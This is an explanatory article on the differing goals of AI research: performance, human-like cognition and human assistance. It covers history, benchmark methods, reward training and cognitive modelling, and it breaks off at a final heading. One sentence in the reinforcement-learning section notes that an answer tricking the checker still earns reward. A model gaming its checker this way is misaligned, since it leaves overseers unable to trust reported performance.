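# The goals of AI research communities and the systems they build

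## Three aims in AI research and how they separated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, translating letters or diagnosing illnesses. Its researchers have never agreed on one purpose. Some want a machine that does a task well by any method, some want one that thinks as people do, and others want one that helps people do their own work better. A single laboratory may pursue all three aims, but each has its own test of success, and a system that passes one test may not pass the others.

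### Three ways to build a diagnosis program

Three hypothetical teams each set out to write a medical diagnosis program at a hospital where doctors miss a certain rare disease in three out of ten cases.

The first team collects patient records with confirmed diagnoses, fits its program to most of them and holds back the rest for a test. It will use any statistical method that raises the score, whether or not a doctor would recognise the result as reasoning. It counts every missed case against the program and aims for none. This is task-performance research, which aims to build a system that scores highly on a defined task by whatever method works. The held-back records and the rule for marking the answers form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems.

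The second team does human-like cognition research, which aims to build a system that reaches its answers as people do, errors included, either to explain the mind or to build on its design. The team records doctors as they reason aloud. Its program forms a few early guesses, requests the tests that doctors request, and stops considering the rare disease when they do. The program should miss about three cases in ten, and these should be the cases that doctors miss, so finding the disease every time would mean that something had gone wrong.

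The third team starts from the doctor's daily work. Its program might point out two test results that fit poorly with her current guess and leave the diagnosis to her. The team measures how many cases doctors miss with and without the program. Even a program with an excellent score of its own may not change that number if doctors ignore its advice or cannot tell when it is wrong. This is human-assistive research, which aims to build systems that make a person more capable while the person keeps control. Much of it belongs to human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers.

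Today all three teams might well start from a language model, a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings) that developers train to predict text. Most general-purpose AI systems are now built on one. Post-training is the later training that turns the language model into a problem solver, an assistant or another product. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and a training program adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The first team could reward correct diagnoses, and the second could reward agreement with what real doctors answered. The third has a harder job, because it wants to reward an effect on the doctor's decisions, which may take weeks to show. Any of the teams could also build an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as ordering tests, reading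 the results and writing the prescription. Someone would then have to decide which of those steps to leave to the doctor.

### Solving problems or studying people

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the mathematician John McCarthy helped to write. Three decades later, a contributor to the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* described the workshop's participants as rebels against the existing ways of studying human behaviour. In his review of the book, McCarthy (1988) replied that the contributor had made this up, or copied it from journalists who had. He recalled that his proposal criticised nobody's way of studying behaviour, because he had not thought the subject relevant "except as a clue to possible effective ways of doing tasks". Among the participants, only Allen Newell and Herbert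 Simon studied how people behave. If there was a revolution, it was in treating the computer as a tool for solving certain classes of problems, so AI began "as a branch of computer science and not as a branch of psychology".

McCarthy wrote this recollection during a quarrel, and it is mainly evidence of what he himself wanted. He still held the position in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), which defines AI for lay readers as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines and describes using computers to understand human intelligence as a related task. Its opening part, *Basic Questions*, adds that AI need not confine itself to biologically observable methods.

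Newell (1982), a participant on the other side, gave his own account in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* and warned readers that he was a partisan in some of the disputes he described. He dated the split between "simulation" and "engineering analysis" to 1955, the start of the field. The engineers liked to point out that nobody builds a flying machine by simulating the flight of birds. Most researchers on the simulation side relied on casual observation and introspection, and only a few examined experimental data on people. Newell's account is closer to McCarthy's than one might expect, since in both, most of the founders used human beings as a source of good ideas and seldom as an object of measurement.

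An early dispute shows how the two aims lead to different verdicts on the same programs. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang published a theorem prover that performed much better than the one Newell and Simon had written with their colleague Cliff Shaw. Wang argued that programmers could do even better by using the right results in mathematical logic. According to Newell, AI researchers answered that they were trying to find out how humans would solve such problems. Wang's program was plainly better at the task, but its speed was irrelevant to whether it explained human reasoning. The researchers' reply would have been more convincing if more of them had been collecting data on humans.

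The disagreement did not cause a crisis. According to Newell, researchers chose a side for much the same reasons that students choose engineering or the behavioural sciences, and then stayed there with only a superficial understanding of how the others worked.

### The proposal for partnership

Newell dated another split, between replacing people and helping them, to about 1960. *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), set out the programme for helping people. Licklider had kept track of his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours calculating to put the data in a common form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He called his sample of one inadequate, but still drew on it to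 propose a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines would search, calculate, plot and simulate. The machine would also do as much diagnosis as it usefully could, but with "a clearly secondary status" in that work.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from a kind of system that was already common, in which engineers tried to automate an operation completely, fell short, and left human operators to do whatever they could not feasibly automate. He observed that these operators were there more to help the system than to be helped by it. A system is therefore not assistive just because it includes a person.

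Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day, but argued that a long period of joint work would come first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone might do much thinking of military significance by 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His case for assistance thus rests partly on timing. A reader who believes that the period of joint work is nearly over can accept the rest of the essay and still prefer to build a machine that works alone.

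Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, relied less on a forecast. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report to the Air Force office that paid for the work, Engelbart (1962) defined his subject as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He pictured an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer as "clerk". The architect draws an excavation into a hillside, specifies walls and moves the whole building five feet. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

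In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) proposed to improve the whole formed by a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods. He concluded that anyone who wanted to improve such a whole would have to run experiments, since no existing theory could analyse and evaluate it. The third team at the hospital is in the same position, because it cannot learn what it needs to know from a benchmark that leaves the doctor out.

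The choice between replacing people and helping them had an obvious ethical side, but Newell remembered researchers treating it as a personal preference to be stated in a paper's preface. Those inclined towards AI mostly ignored it. The choice became important only when interactive programs offered technical problems as exciting as those of intelligent machines. The leading example was Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's program for drawing on a screen. Many people who chose this kind of work never became part of AI as it developed into an established field.

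Newell's two splits produce four combinations, including the three aims. In the fourth, a system helps people by simulating thought, as a tutoring program does when it models how pupils go wrong in subtraction.

### Money, machines and standards of proof

AI and HCI both claimed Newell and Simon as founders but remained far apart for half a century, and these differences of purpose do not fully explain why. In *AI and HCI* (2009), Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who had spent much of his career in AI groups, looked for the reasons in the two fields' working conditions, starting with their sponsors. Governments paid for most AI research and could wait a long time for results, until they lost patience. HCI got its support and its research problems from companies that sold to a mass market and wanted quick returns. The hardware differed accordingly. AI researchers needed expensive mainframes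 and later special workstations, while HCI researchers concentrated on machines cheap enough for wide use.

The two groups also disagreed about how to judge research. Many early AI researchers were mathematicians and logicians, who took theorem proving and board games as model problems because a few exact rules define them. HCI researchers held that formal rules are not enough to design a complex interaction, and that designers must test interfaces with people early and often. They considered a small usability test good evidence if it exposed a large flaw, but such a test could look trivial beside a promise of general intelligence. At MCC, an American research consortium of the 1980s where Grudin worked, managers turned down some HCI projects because they offered no prospect of a tenfold gain in productivity.

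Grudin argued from this that HCI languished when AI was in favour and grew when AI funding fell. His most direct example is Sketchpad, which Sutherland built as a graduate student. Early enthusiasm for AI had cooled by 1960, and the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for their large government-funded computers, so Sutherland got access to them. During the long AI downturn that began in the mid-1970s, influential HCI laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere. After the AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, attendance at the main American AI conference fell from between 4,000 and 5,000 in 1986–88 to under 2,000 in 1991, while computer science departments added HCI to their core teaching and hired staff for it.

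Three swings are little evidence that HCI gains when AI declines and loses when AI recovers, and some of Grudin's own facts count against it. The main professional society for HCI held its first conference in 1983, while AI funding was rising steeply, and the success of the Macintosh brought computer scientists into HCI during the same boom. MCC hired many HCI researchers, including Grudin, to work on its AI-oriented projects. In the downturn that followed, the National Science Foundation moved much of its budget for human interaction to AI topics, when the pattern would have had money moving from AI to HCI. The two fields did compete for funds, but the rise of cheap personal computers explains much of HCI's growth without that competition.

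The two camps also shared a patron at first. In 1962 Licklider, the advocate of partnership, became head of the computing office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and McCarthy credited him with much of AI's good fortune there. Grudin puts the budget of one beneficiary, MIT's Project MAC, at $14 million for 1963 and more than $20 million a year by the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars. The difference in sponsors that Grudin describes became marked later, once companies were selling computers to people who could choose whether to buy them.

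Grudin's history is also narrower than its title. It follows the research community around one society, SIGCHI, with its CHI conference and a few journals, and omits most HCI work in ergonomics, management information systems and information science. The gap between AI and HCI was smaller in ergonomics, since the American and British governments paid specialists to study how people used speech recognisers and expert systems. The history is also mainly about the United States. It covers Britain chiefly through its spending and the critical Lighthill report of 1973, after which AI funding there almost vanished, and Japan through a programme that frightened other governments into spending more. McCarthy remarked that European AI had long lived on crumbs from the established sciences. Where AI had so little funding, it could hardly have drawn many resources away from HCI.

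### Other ways to divide the field

The best-known classification of AI definitions comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. They sort definitions by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality. The four resulting categories are thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally. Research on human-like cognition corresponds to thinking humanly. Task-performance research is closest to acting rationally, which Russell and Norvig favour, although a program that only scores well on one benchmark falls far short of their ideal of an agent that does the best it can in any situation it meets. A program that passes for human in conversation by any available trick acts humanly, but here it counts as task performance, with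 imitation as the task. Human-assistive research fits none of the four categories, because they all describe the machine, and whether a machine helps depends on what happens to the person who uses it.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and one of the founders of human-computer interaction, distinguishes two goals in *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals* (2020): useful applications and emulation, which means understanding human abilities and building computers that match or exceed them. Emulation therefore combines performance with human likeness, which McCarthy's account keeps apart. The first hospital team's program exceeds human performance without emulating anyone, because it finds every case of the rare disease by a method no doctor uses. Shneiderman uses two goals because he wants to know whether designers picture a computer as a stand-in for a person or as a tool for a person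 to use, and how the stand-in works matters little to that question. It matters a great deal to anyone who asks what can be inferred from a system's high score, or whether a machine that reasons as people do would be safer, so those questions require three aims.

The community described for each aim is an ideal type, a simplified description that real people and projects fit to varying degrees. Newell and Simon worked on AI both as computer science and as psychology. Eric Horvitz served as president of AI's American professional association and wrote on interfaces in which the user and the program share the initiative. Developers of a chat assistant today may compare versions by benchmark scores, give the chosen one a conversational manner, and sell it as help with the customer's work. A statement about task-performance researchers therefore describes work done with that aim, by people who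 may also have others.

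## Building systems that perform tasks

By the standard of task-performance research, Hao Wang's theorem prover was better than the one by Newell, Simon and Shaw, regardless of how people prove theorems.

Koch and Peterson (2024) drew on 45 interviews for their history of this community, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. François Chollet, who helped develop Google's TensorFlow software for training neural networks, told them that researchers build systems and rate those systems by what they can do: "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering." Chollet was partly complaining, but others have defended the same attitude. In a 2017 award speech at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to alchemy, because nobody could explain why its methods worked. Yann LeCun, who had built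 such networks since the 1980s, replied that researchers who keep to methods they can analyse and ignore others that work better are like someone who looks for lost car keys under the street light after dropping them somewhere else.

### A shared test and a public ranking

Researchers compare programs using the common task method. They agree on a task and on one collection of examples with known answers. The organisers split the collection into a training set, which competitors use to fit their programs, and a test set, whose answers they keep hidden until the programs have responded. A metric, which is a scoring rule agreed in advance, turns the responses into a number, and a public leaderboard ranks the programs by score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a benchmark into the same parts and illustrates them with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which researchers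 tested new techniques for years.

The simplest metric is mean accuracy:

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of test cases, and each s is 1 if the program got that case right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first hospital team holds back five records, and the first and fourth patients have the rare disease. The program answers "disease" for the first, third and fourth. Its one mistake is the third patient, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. A program that always answers "no disease" would score 60 per cent on these records. If only one patient in a hundred had the disease, that program would score 99 per cent without finding any cases, so this team would do better to measure the share of patients with the disease that a program identifies.

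The test cases must be new to the program, because a program that had only memorized the training answers would score perfectly on the training set and could still fail on the next patient. Statisticians therefore advise researchers to keep the test set hidden, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet, where competitors could repeatedly test and adjust their programs. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning", since by the textbook rules they should not have worked. Many modern tests keep their questions private, although competitors can still adjust their programs based on the scores they see.

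### From speech recognition to deep learning

The method grew out of a lack of trust. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote that speech recognition attracted money much as "schemes for turning water into gasoline" did, and funders mostly avoided the subject until the mid-1980s. In other areas of AI, the Pentagon's DARPA (formerly ARPA) kept giving large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the knowledge to assess the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they judged presentations partly by how nervous the speaker seemed and by the facial expressions of the other grant holders.

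According to Koch and Peterson, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a contest in 1985. Each team would write a program to transcribe recordings it had not processed before, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods. One researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but money was scarce and people took part.

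Charles Wayne, also of DARPA, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had written rules for recognising speech. The company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical program that uses examples to estimate which sequence of words most probably produced the sounds. Linguists had dismissed this statistical approach, which dated from the 1960s, as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, which might have been luck, so the organisers invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach won clearly. The contests scored entries by counting correct words, a crude measure that ignored grammar, idiom and the importance of each word, but they settled a dispute that years of argument had left open.

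This account relies on the memories of people who ran the contests or built the winning program, and they have reason to see 1987 as a turning point. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes another beginning, when a graduate student named David Aha put a set of standard datasets online so that machine learning researchers could compare their programs. In both histories, shared datasets then became central to the field.

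For about 25 years no single kind of program kept winning. That changed in 2012 at the ImageNet contest, where programs had to name the objects in photographs. A neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as LeCun's 1989 network, but its makers trained it on graphics processors with 1.3 million labelled pictures. According to Koch and Peterson, LeCun's network had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable settings, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million settings.

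### General methods and more computation

AlexNet won without any new idea about how people see. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, believes that most large advances in AI have come about in the same way. His argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) rests on the falling price of computation. During a project of a few years, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computation, so they can improve a program fastest by building in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it, such as search and learning, overtake programs with built-in knowledge.

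Sutton's best-known example is chess. The machine that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton also disagrees with research on human-like cognition. He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe how people think about space or objects, and should build in only methods that can discover such things.

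The speech contests and AlexNet both fit the argument. However, the argument is easier to apply to the past than to a choice between two current projects, because a general method may need decades of cheaper computation before it outperforms the alternatives, and some never do. People also still have to design the general methods. Today's language models depend on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Sutton could answer that the transformer contains almost nothing specific to language and succeeded because it could learn from more data. A contributor to the interview collection *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) takes a middle position. The contributor describes machine learning as a balance between data and the assumptions that designers build in, and expects better built-in assumptions to return.

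Cost is a more practical difficulty. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, but companies have also been buying much more of it. Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the price of training one model had risen from $1 million to $100 million while the models had become perhaps twice as good. This was only an impression, but spending cannot keep growing a hundredfold. Developers have since also begun using computation to let models practise.

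### Training on answers that a program can check

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that mathematics suits this kind of practice because an answer is either right or wrong and a model can learn from its mistakes. Developers need many problems and a program that checks answers. The checker can compare the answer to a sum with a stored result, run code on test inputs, or check a proof with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument.

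Suppose a language model writes eight attempts at one problem and the checker accepts three. Each accepted attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.375. In one common method, the training program compares each attempt's reward with this average. It makes the three accepted attempts more probable, because they earned 0.625 more than the average, and the five rejected attempts less probable, because they earned 0.375 less. It then moves to the next problem and repeats the process many thousands of times. If all eight attempts fail, they all earn the average and the model learns nothing, so developers look for problems that it can solve some of the time.

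The training has one objective, expected reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, x is a problem drawn at random from the training set, and y is an answer the model produces with those settings. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and E means the average over problems and answers, weighted by their probability. J is therefore the chance that the model answers a random training problem correctly, and training searches for the settings that make J as large as possible. Mean accuracy on a leaderboard is the same kind of quantity, but it is measured on problems the model has not practised on.

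Nobody has to show the model how a person would solve the problem. The checker for a sum examines only the final result, so the model may reach it in a way no mathematician would, and an answer that tricks the checker also earns the reward. The method is also harder to use when results can't be checked quickly. The hospital team can reward correct diagnoses only for patients whose illness doctors have already confirmed, and no program can verify that an essay is good the way Lean verifies a proof.

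AI models improved quickly at school mathematics. About five years ago, OpenAI gave a set of basic word problems to children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60 per cent, and to its own model, which scored 55 per cent. Mint reported that the engineers were overjoyed. Two years later, the company's best model solved the same problems easily.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a much harder test from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve. The hardest group, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

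When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent (QbitAI, 2026, *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!*). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19 to 31 per cent (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent.

In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems. In Tier 4 it repaired 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. If each of those 19 errors had caused the scoring program to reject a correct answer, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on the original set. The old and new scores are therefore not strictly comparable, and some of the next rise in scores may come from the repairs. On the corrected set, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest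 problems* reports about 75 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 88 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, or 40 of the 41 problems on which Epoch normally scores models. The other two of the 43 problems are public. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98 per cent and lists reinforcement learning as part of the research behind the model.

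OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which raises the suspicion that its models were trained on the test problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* includes a check for this on the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI held and 55 per cent of the 20 that it did not. Training on the test should have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI held. The numbers of problems are small, and the check used an earlier model than Astra.

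*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a newer test in which an AI system must prove or disprove unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each system works without human help, has a budget of $300 per problem and must write its proof in Lean. Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and four other systems solved none.

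On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of new mathematics by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). This result does not conflict with the fixed-test result, since the models, problems and budgets differ, but the two are different kinds of evidence. A fixed test counts every failure, whereas a list of solved problems gives no success rate unless the developer also discloses how many problems the model tried and at what cost. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, has complained that developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures.

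### The case for a common standard

The main advantage of the common task method, which is also the source of Tao's complaint, is that competitors cannot choose their own evidence. Even someone who considers an approach hopeless can count its errors. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning was stigmatised before 2012, and that people began to change their minds only after striking results on a benchmark they all understood. He thinks that without such benchmarks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not accept it.

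A shared standard also lets researchers build on one another's work. When entrants publish their methods, the next team can start with the best one and see within days whether a change improves it. Researchers from statistics or physics can join without first taking a position on the nature of intelligence. The standard can also extend beyond human ability. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no person has found, so a developer can train and test a system beyond the human level without a theory of how mathematicians think. Such a system still depends heavily on human thought, because it starts as a language model trained on what people have written.

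Koch and Peterson argue for the approach from history. From the 1950s to the 1980s, leading AI researchers had generous grants and chose their own questions, and they split into schools that could not settle their differences. The fastest progress came after outsiders set the tasks. This seriously challenges the common belief that scientists need freedom to explore, but it is only one case. Computers and data also became far more plentiful over the same decades, and there is no comparison field that had the computers but not the contests.

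### What influential papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined what this community says it is trying to achieve. They selected 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and marked every property the paper presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

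| What the annotators found | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Performance presented as a value | 96% |
| Generalisation to new cases | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| No mention of any need in society | 68% |
| A rigorous argument linking the work to such a need | 4% |
| No mention of possible harm | 98% |

No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent between the two periods.

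Different annotators might have marked some sentences differently. Pairs of annotators working independently on 40 per cent of the papers agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained, though they agreed well on which values were most common. The main percentages are so lopsided that a few disputed sentences would not change the overall result. The choice of papers limits the finding more. Authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers, so the study can show what they expected reviewers to reward but not what they privately cared about. The sample also ends in 2019, a year before NeurIPS began to ask authors for a statement on the wider effects of their work.

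### Whether one standard crowds out other research

Koch and Peterson call the result of this history an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. To measure it, they searched about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 for words associated with five approaches to AI. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to career incentives, because the safest plan for a researcher who needs a record score to publish in a good venue is to slightly improve the current best method. Large companies had similar reasons to prefer a bigger network to an untested idea. By 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, compared with about $6 billion from the American government.

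One loss critics point to is the learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which papers on machine learning used to include. It made programs that learned from little data look good, but tables of final accuracy have largely replaced it. Critics also note that some of the older methods were easier to explain and cheaper to run. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds problems with the huge datasets that the winning approach needs, including breaches of privacy and copyright and harm to underpaid data workers.

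Publication counts cannot show whether rival approaches were crowded out or whether researchers left them because they worked less well. Koch and Peterson's own history also makes it hard to blame the common task method alone. Between the late 1980s and 2012, the field used benchmarks and still had a healthy variety of approaches, because several were about equally accurate and reviewers also cared about theory. Variety declined once one approach kept winning. Birhane and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the papers in their sample presented efficiency as desirable, which suggests that other values did not vanish, though part of the sample predates deep learning's success. Organisers could address the complaint that tables leave out cost and data by adding columns for them while keeping the contest.

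Wilson's defence doesn't extend to an approach that needs ten more years of work before it can compete on a benchmark, however good it may become. A benchmark helped neural networks because by 2012 they could outperform other methods. They had been out of favour for much of the previous decade, and survived because a few researchers and funders supported them without record scores.

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) proposes judging a paper by its idea, with experiments designed to test that idea, and giving much less weight to small leaderboard gains. This would help immature approaches, but it would return the decision to reviewers, whose work deep learning has made harder. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* points out that deep networks are so opaque that experts struggle to assess them except by their scores.

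## Building systems that think as people do

The second team at the hospital wants a program that makes the same mistakes as doctors. Some researchers build such programs to explain the mind, because writing a theory as a program makes them specify every step, including awkward ones that a description in words could skip. Others want better machines, and study people because people learn quickly and cope with unfamiliar situations. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its review of AI and cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and others.

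Someone who only wants to build a better machine can copy human thinking loosely. Transformers, for example, use a mechanism called attention, which Mao and colleagues trace to theories of human attention, although the machine version works by learning statistical associations between words. That is good enough for translation software, but a psychologist who offered it as an explanation of human attention would have to show that people do something similar.

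Even a strict psychologist cannot copy everything about human thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 1945 joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener: "The best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat." A modeller has to decide what to match, which might be the nerve cells, the sequence of steps or only the answers.

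### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and Shaw tried to reproduce the sequence of steps people take when solving a problem. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) of 1957 used means-ends analysis. It looked for a difference between the present situation and the goal, then picked an action that would reduce it. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. The procedure was the same for every kind of puzzle, but for each kind the researchers supplied a list of actions, a list of possible differences ranked by difficulty, and a table showing which actions reduced which differences.

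Suppose there are three pegs, and a small disc lies on top of a large one on the left peg. The goal is to get both discs to the right peg, moving one at a time and never placing the large disc on the small one. Means-ends analysis solves the puzzle like this:

1. Both discs are on the wrong peg. The large disc is harder to move, so the program deals with it first.
2. The small disc is in the way. The program sets itself the goal of moving the small disc somewhere other than the right peg, where the large one has to go.
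3. It moves the small disc to the middle peg and the large disc to the right peg.
4. Only the small disc is now out of place, so the program moves it to the right peg.

A program that simply moved each disc towards its destination would start by putting the small disc on the right peg, where it would block the large one.

To find out whether people work this way, Newell and Simon gave students exercises in symbolic logic, presented as a game of turning one string of symbols into another by fixed rules. The students thought aloud, and Newell and Simon compared the transcript with a printed record of the program's goals and actions on the same problem.

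In a transcript that Newell and Simon published in 1961, a student working on a logic exercise wanted to remove a symbol from an expression, found a rule that would do it, and applied the rule to both halves. A second rule then almost fitted, but one letter lacked a negation sign, so the student looked for a way to add one. Their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), also made removing an obstacle its next goal. But the student then decided it would have been better to apply the first rule only to the left half, and went back to do so. GPS had no way to reconsider an earlier step. Someone who only wanted the exercise solved could ignore this difference, but to Newell and Simon it showed that their theory was incomplete.

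The method had weaknesses. People can't report every thought, and talking as they work may change how they think. Newell and Simon examined only a few students in this detail and judged the resemblance largely by reading the two records side by side. They could also adjust the program after seeing a transcript, which makes a good match weaker evidence.

### One set of mechanisms for many tasks

Newell later argued that psychologists were building separate models of separate experiments, which would never combine into a theory of the mind. He wanted a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, learning and decision that a modeller uses for every task. The modeller may change the program's knowledge but not how its memory works, and so has less freedom to adjust the program to fit each new result. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built an architecture called Soar, and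 the psychologist John Anderson developed another, ACT-R.

ACT-R stores facts in one memory and skills as if-then rules in another. It applies one rule at a time, usually taking about a twentieth of a second for each. The time it needs to recall a fact depends on how often and how recently it has used the fact. Leaving out the effects of context and random variation, the equations are:

B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

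T = F × e^(−B)

Each t is the number of seconds since one use of the fact, B is the fact's activation, T is the time needed to recall it, and F is a constant that the modeller estimates from data. Suppose F is 0.1 seconds. If the program used a fact once, 100 seconds ago, the sum in brackets is 0.1 and recall takes 1 second. If it used the fact again 25 seconds ago, the sum rises to 0.3 and recall takes a third of a second. When activation falls below a threshold, the program fails to recall the fact, a limit that an engineer designing a database would have no reason to include. The same equation therefore predicts both how long people take to recall a fact and when they forget it, and experimenters can check both predictions.

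### When a mistake is evidence

A cognitive model is a program meant to reproduce how people perform a task. Researchers judge it by how closely its choices, response times and errors match those of people. The errors are often the most informative, because many methods may produce the right answer but only a few produce a particular wrong one.

Some children learning subtraction take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever digit is on top. The table shows two programs and a hypothetical pupil who does this.

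| Problem | Pupil | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 − 21 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 52 − 17 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| 83 − 46 | 43 | 37 | 43 |
| 70 − 25 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| Correct answers | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Same answer as the pupil | | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Program A calculates more accurately than Program B but is a worse model of how the pupil thinks. Program B predicts that the pupil will answer 67 to 91 − 38, which a teacher can test. A third program that gave random wrong answers to three problems out of four would match the pupil's error rate without explaining any of the errors. Response times can also help test a model. A pupil who borrows correctly should take longer on problems that require borrowing, while one who uses the faulty rule should not.

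In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of papers on how machines might understand other minds, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe the disagreement in general terms. They write that cognitive scientists treat a bias as evidence of how the mind is structured, while engineers treat it as a fault to correct. The chess program Maia is meant to predict the moves people will make, so it has to predict their blunders too.

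Da Pelo and colleagues turn the standard into a formula. Their accuracy score is 1 / (1 + |Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the program's accuracy and people's. If people get 70 per cent right, a program that gets 90 per cent and one that gets 50 per cent both score 0.83. Their score for response time works the same way, so a program loses points for being faster than people as well as for being slower. This measure is crude if time is counted in raw seconds, since a new chip would change the score without changing the program's method. Cognitive modellers usually learn more from seeing which problems take longer than others.

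### Learning from a few examples

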